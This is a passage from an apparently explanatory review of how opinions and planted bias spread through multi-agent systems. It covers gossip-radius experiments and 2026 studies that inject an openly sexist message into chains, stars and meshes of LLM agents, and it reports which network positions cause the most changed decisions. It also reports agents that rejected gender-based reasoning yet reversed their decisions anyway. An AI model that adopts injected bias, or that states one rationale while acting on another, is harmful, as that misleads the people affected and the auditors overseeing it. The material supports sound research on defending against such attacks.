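In all these systems the designer decides how many agents hear an opinion. Wu and Silva varied that number by changing the radius within which agents averaged their neighbours' opinions. They ran each setting ten times in two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, 15 agents played in groups of five that changed every round. In Harvest, ten agents gathered apples and could temporarily knock one another out of the game.

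| Who shares opinions | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Apples per agent in Harvest | Sustainability in Harvest | Equality in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and no reputations | Almost none | About 50 | Lowest | High |
| Nobody (private reputations) | Not reported | Over 110 | Better, but very uneven between runs | High |
| Agents within the radius | About 95% | Over 110 | Higher and steadier | High |
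| Everyone | About 95% | The most | Highest | Lowest |

How widely agents shared gossip hardly mattered in the prisoner's dilemma, though cooperation developed more slowly and varied more when they shared it with everyone. Wu and Silva suggest that gossip added little because agents met so many others directly.

The reward scheme may also explain the result. Each agent's reward included its reputation, which was the average of the whole population's opinions of it, from −1 to 1, even when agents kept those opinions to themselves. Among cooperators, an agent that always cooperated would earn 2 from the game and 1 from its reputation, for a total of 3. One that always defected would earn 3 from the game but lose 1 through its reputation, for a total of 2. Cooperation therefore earned a higher reward even if no agent acted on the opinions it heard.

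In Harvest, agents that shared opinions more widely collected more apples and left more to regrow, but the apples were less evenly distributed. This was probably because everyone targeted agents with bad reputations. Agents that shared opinions with the whole population were the most likely to aim their knockouts at them. An agent that keeps getting knocked out has few chances to improve its reputation, much like a seller that a marketplace has moved down its rankings. Local sharing kept most of the benefit without this drawback.

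Because the agents all used the same assessment rule and reported truthfully, the experiment tests how widely opinions spread more than how bias spreads. If that rule were prejudiced, wider sharing might spread the prejudice just as efficiently.

### Planting a biased agent

Few experiments place a biased agent in networks of different shapes and measure how the bias spreads. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that little is known even about whether interaction strengthens or weakens a bias given to individual agents in their prompts.

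*Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test. Five copies of a model read a person's record and predicted whether the person earned over $50,000, would reoffend or would return to hospital. They then passed their answers and reasons to one another. The researchers replaced some of these messages with an openly sexist one, which always answered yes for men and no for women. They ran each network with and without the planted messages, using the same random seeds, and counted how many later decisions changed.

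The five networks were a chain, a cycle (a chain whose last agent reports back to the first), a star, a mesh in which each agent heard three others, and a fully connected network. For Qwen3-8B, the model that adopted the bias most clearly, the results included these:

| Network | Source of the planted message | Later decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | First agent | 25% at the next agent |
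| Chain | Second agent | 32% at the next agent |
| Star | Central agent | 27% at the outer agents, 22% in the centre's own final decision |
| Star | One to three of the four outer agents | Almost none |
| Star | All four outer agents | 13.5% in the centre's final decision |
| Mesh | Four of the five agents | Up to 10% on average |
| Fully connected | Four of the five agents | Up to 12% on average |

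The star result fits the averaging models, in which a central agent passes its errors to everyone. The chain result is also unsurprising, since each agent hears from only one other, so a biased message is the only one it receives. In the fully connected network, one biased message is a quarter of what each agent receives. The networks also differed in how many times agents answered and whether a vote or a single agent decided the outcome, so the effect of network shape alone is uncertain.

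A message planted near the end of these chains usually did more damage than one planted near the start. With Gemma-4-26B, an average of 17% of decisions changed when the first agent was the source, and 30% when the fourth was. This differs from DeGroot's model, where the agent at the head of the queue that Golub and Jackson describe has most of the influence. Each agent in these chains reread the person's record before deciding, which gave it a chance to correct what it had heard. An agent passing on gossip usually has no such record to check.

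Chataigner and colleagues suggest that agents resist open sexism but miss it once another agent has paraphrased it. In the cycle, the first agent changed 14% of its final decisions when the agent just before it sent the sexist message, and 28% when the message started one step further back. In a sample of cases, some agents explicitly rejected gender-based reasoning and still reversed their decisions. They dismissed a woman's education or investment income as insufficient, while accepting weaker evidence for a man.

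Not every model followed the bias. Gemma-4-26B often moved against it in chains and cycles. Gemma-4-12B changed up to 20% of its final decisions in a chain, but the changes largely cancelled out, so the gap between men and women barely moved. An auditor who measured only that gap would conclude the message had almost no effect. When the researchers planted random answers instead, Qwen3-8B still changed many decisions but showed little tendency to follow the planted answers, so the sexist content does seem to have steered it.

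In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) varied the number of biased agents instead of the network's shape. Fifty Llama 3.2 agents, all connected to each other, discussed four policy questions for ten rounds, with opinions measured on a scale from −2 to 2. Up to ten were biased agents whose opinion stayed at +2, while the rest started between −1 and 1. With ten biased agents, the others moved 1.5 to 1.9 points towards +2. On three of the questions, they also moved 0.7 to 0.8 points with no biased agents present, so part of the shift came from the model's own leanings.

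Berjawi and colleagues report that this shift is much larger than the 0.47 points predicted by a classical model. But they assumed that agents in that model keep half their weight on their first opinions. Under plain DeGroot averaging, each agent would hear 39 neutral agents and 10 biased ones, so its distance from +2 would shrink to 39/49 of its previous value each round. After ten rounds, an agent that started at 0 would have moved about 1.8 points. The language models may therefore be no more suggestible than agents that simply average opinions, though they seem to hold on to their first opinions less than the classical model assumes.

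A network can also skew judgments when nobody has planted a bias. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) connected agents in series, in parallel and in other arrangements, and found that bias grew as information passed through them. The last agent, which summarised the discussion, was more biased than the first. Removing a known bad recommender would not prevent this bias, because the researchers hadn't added one.
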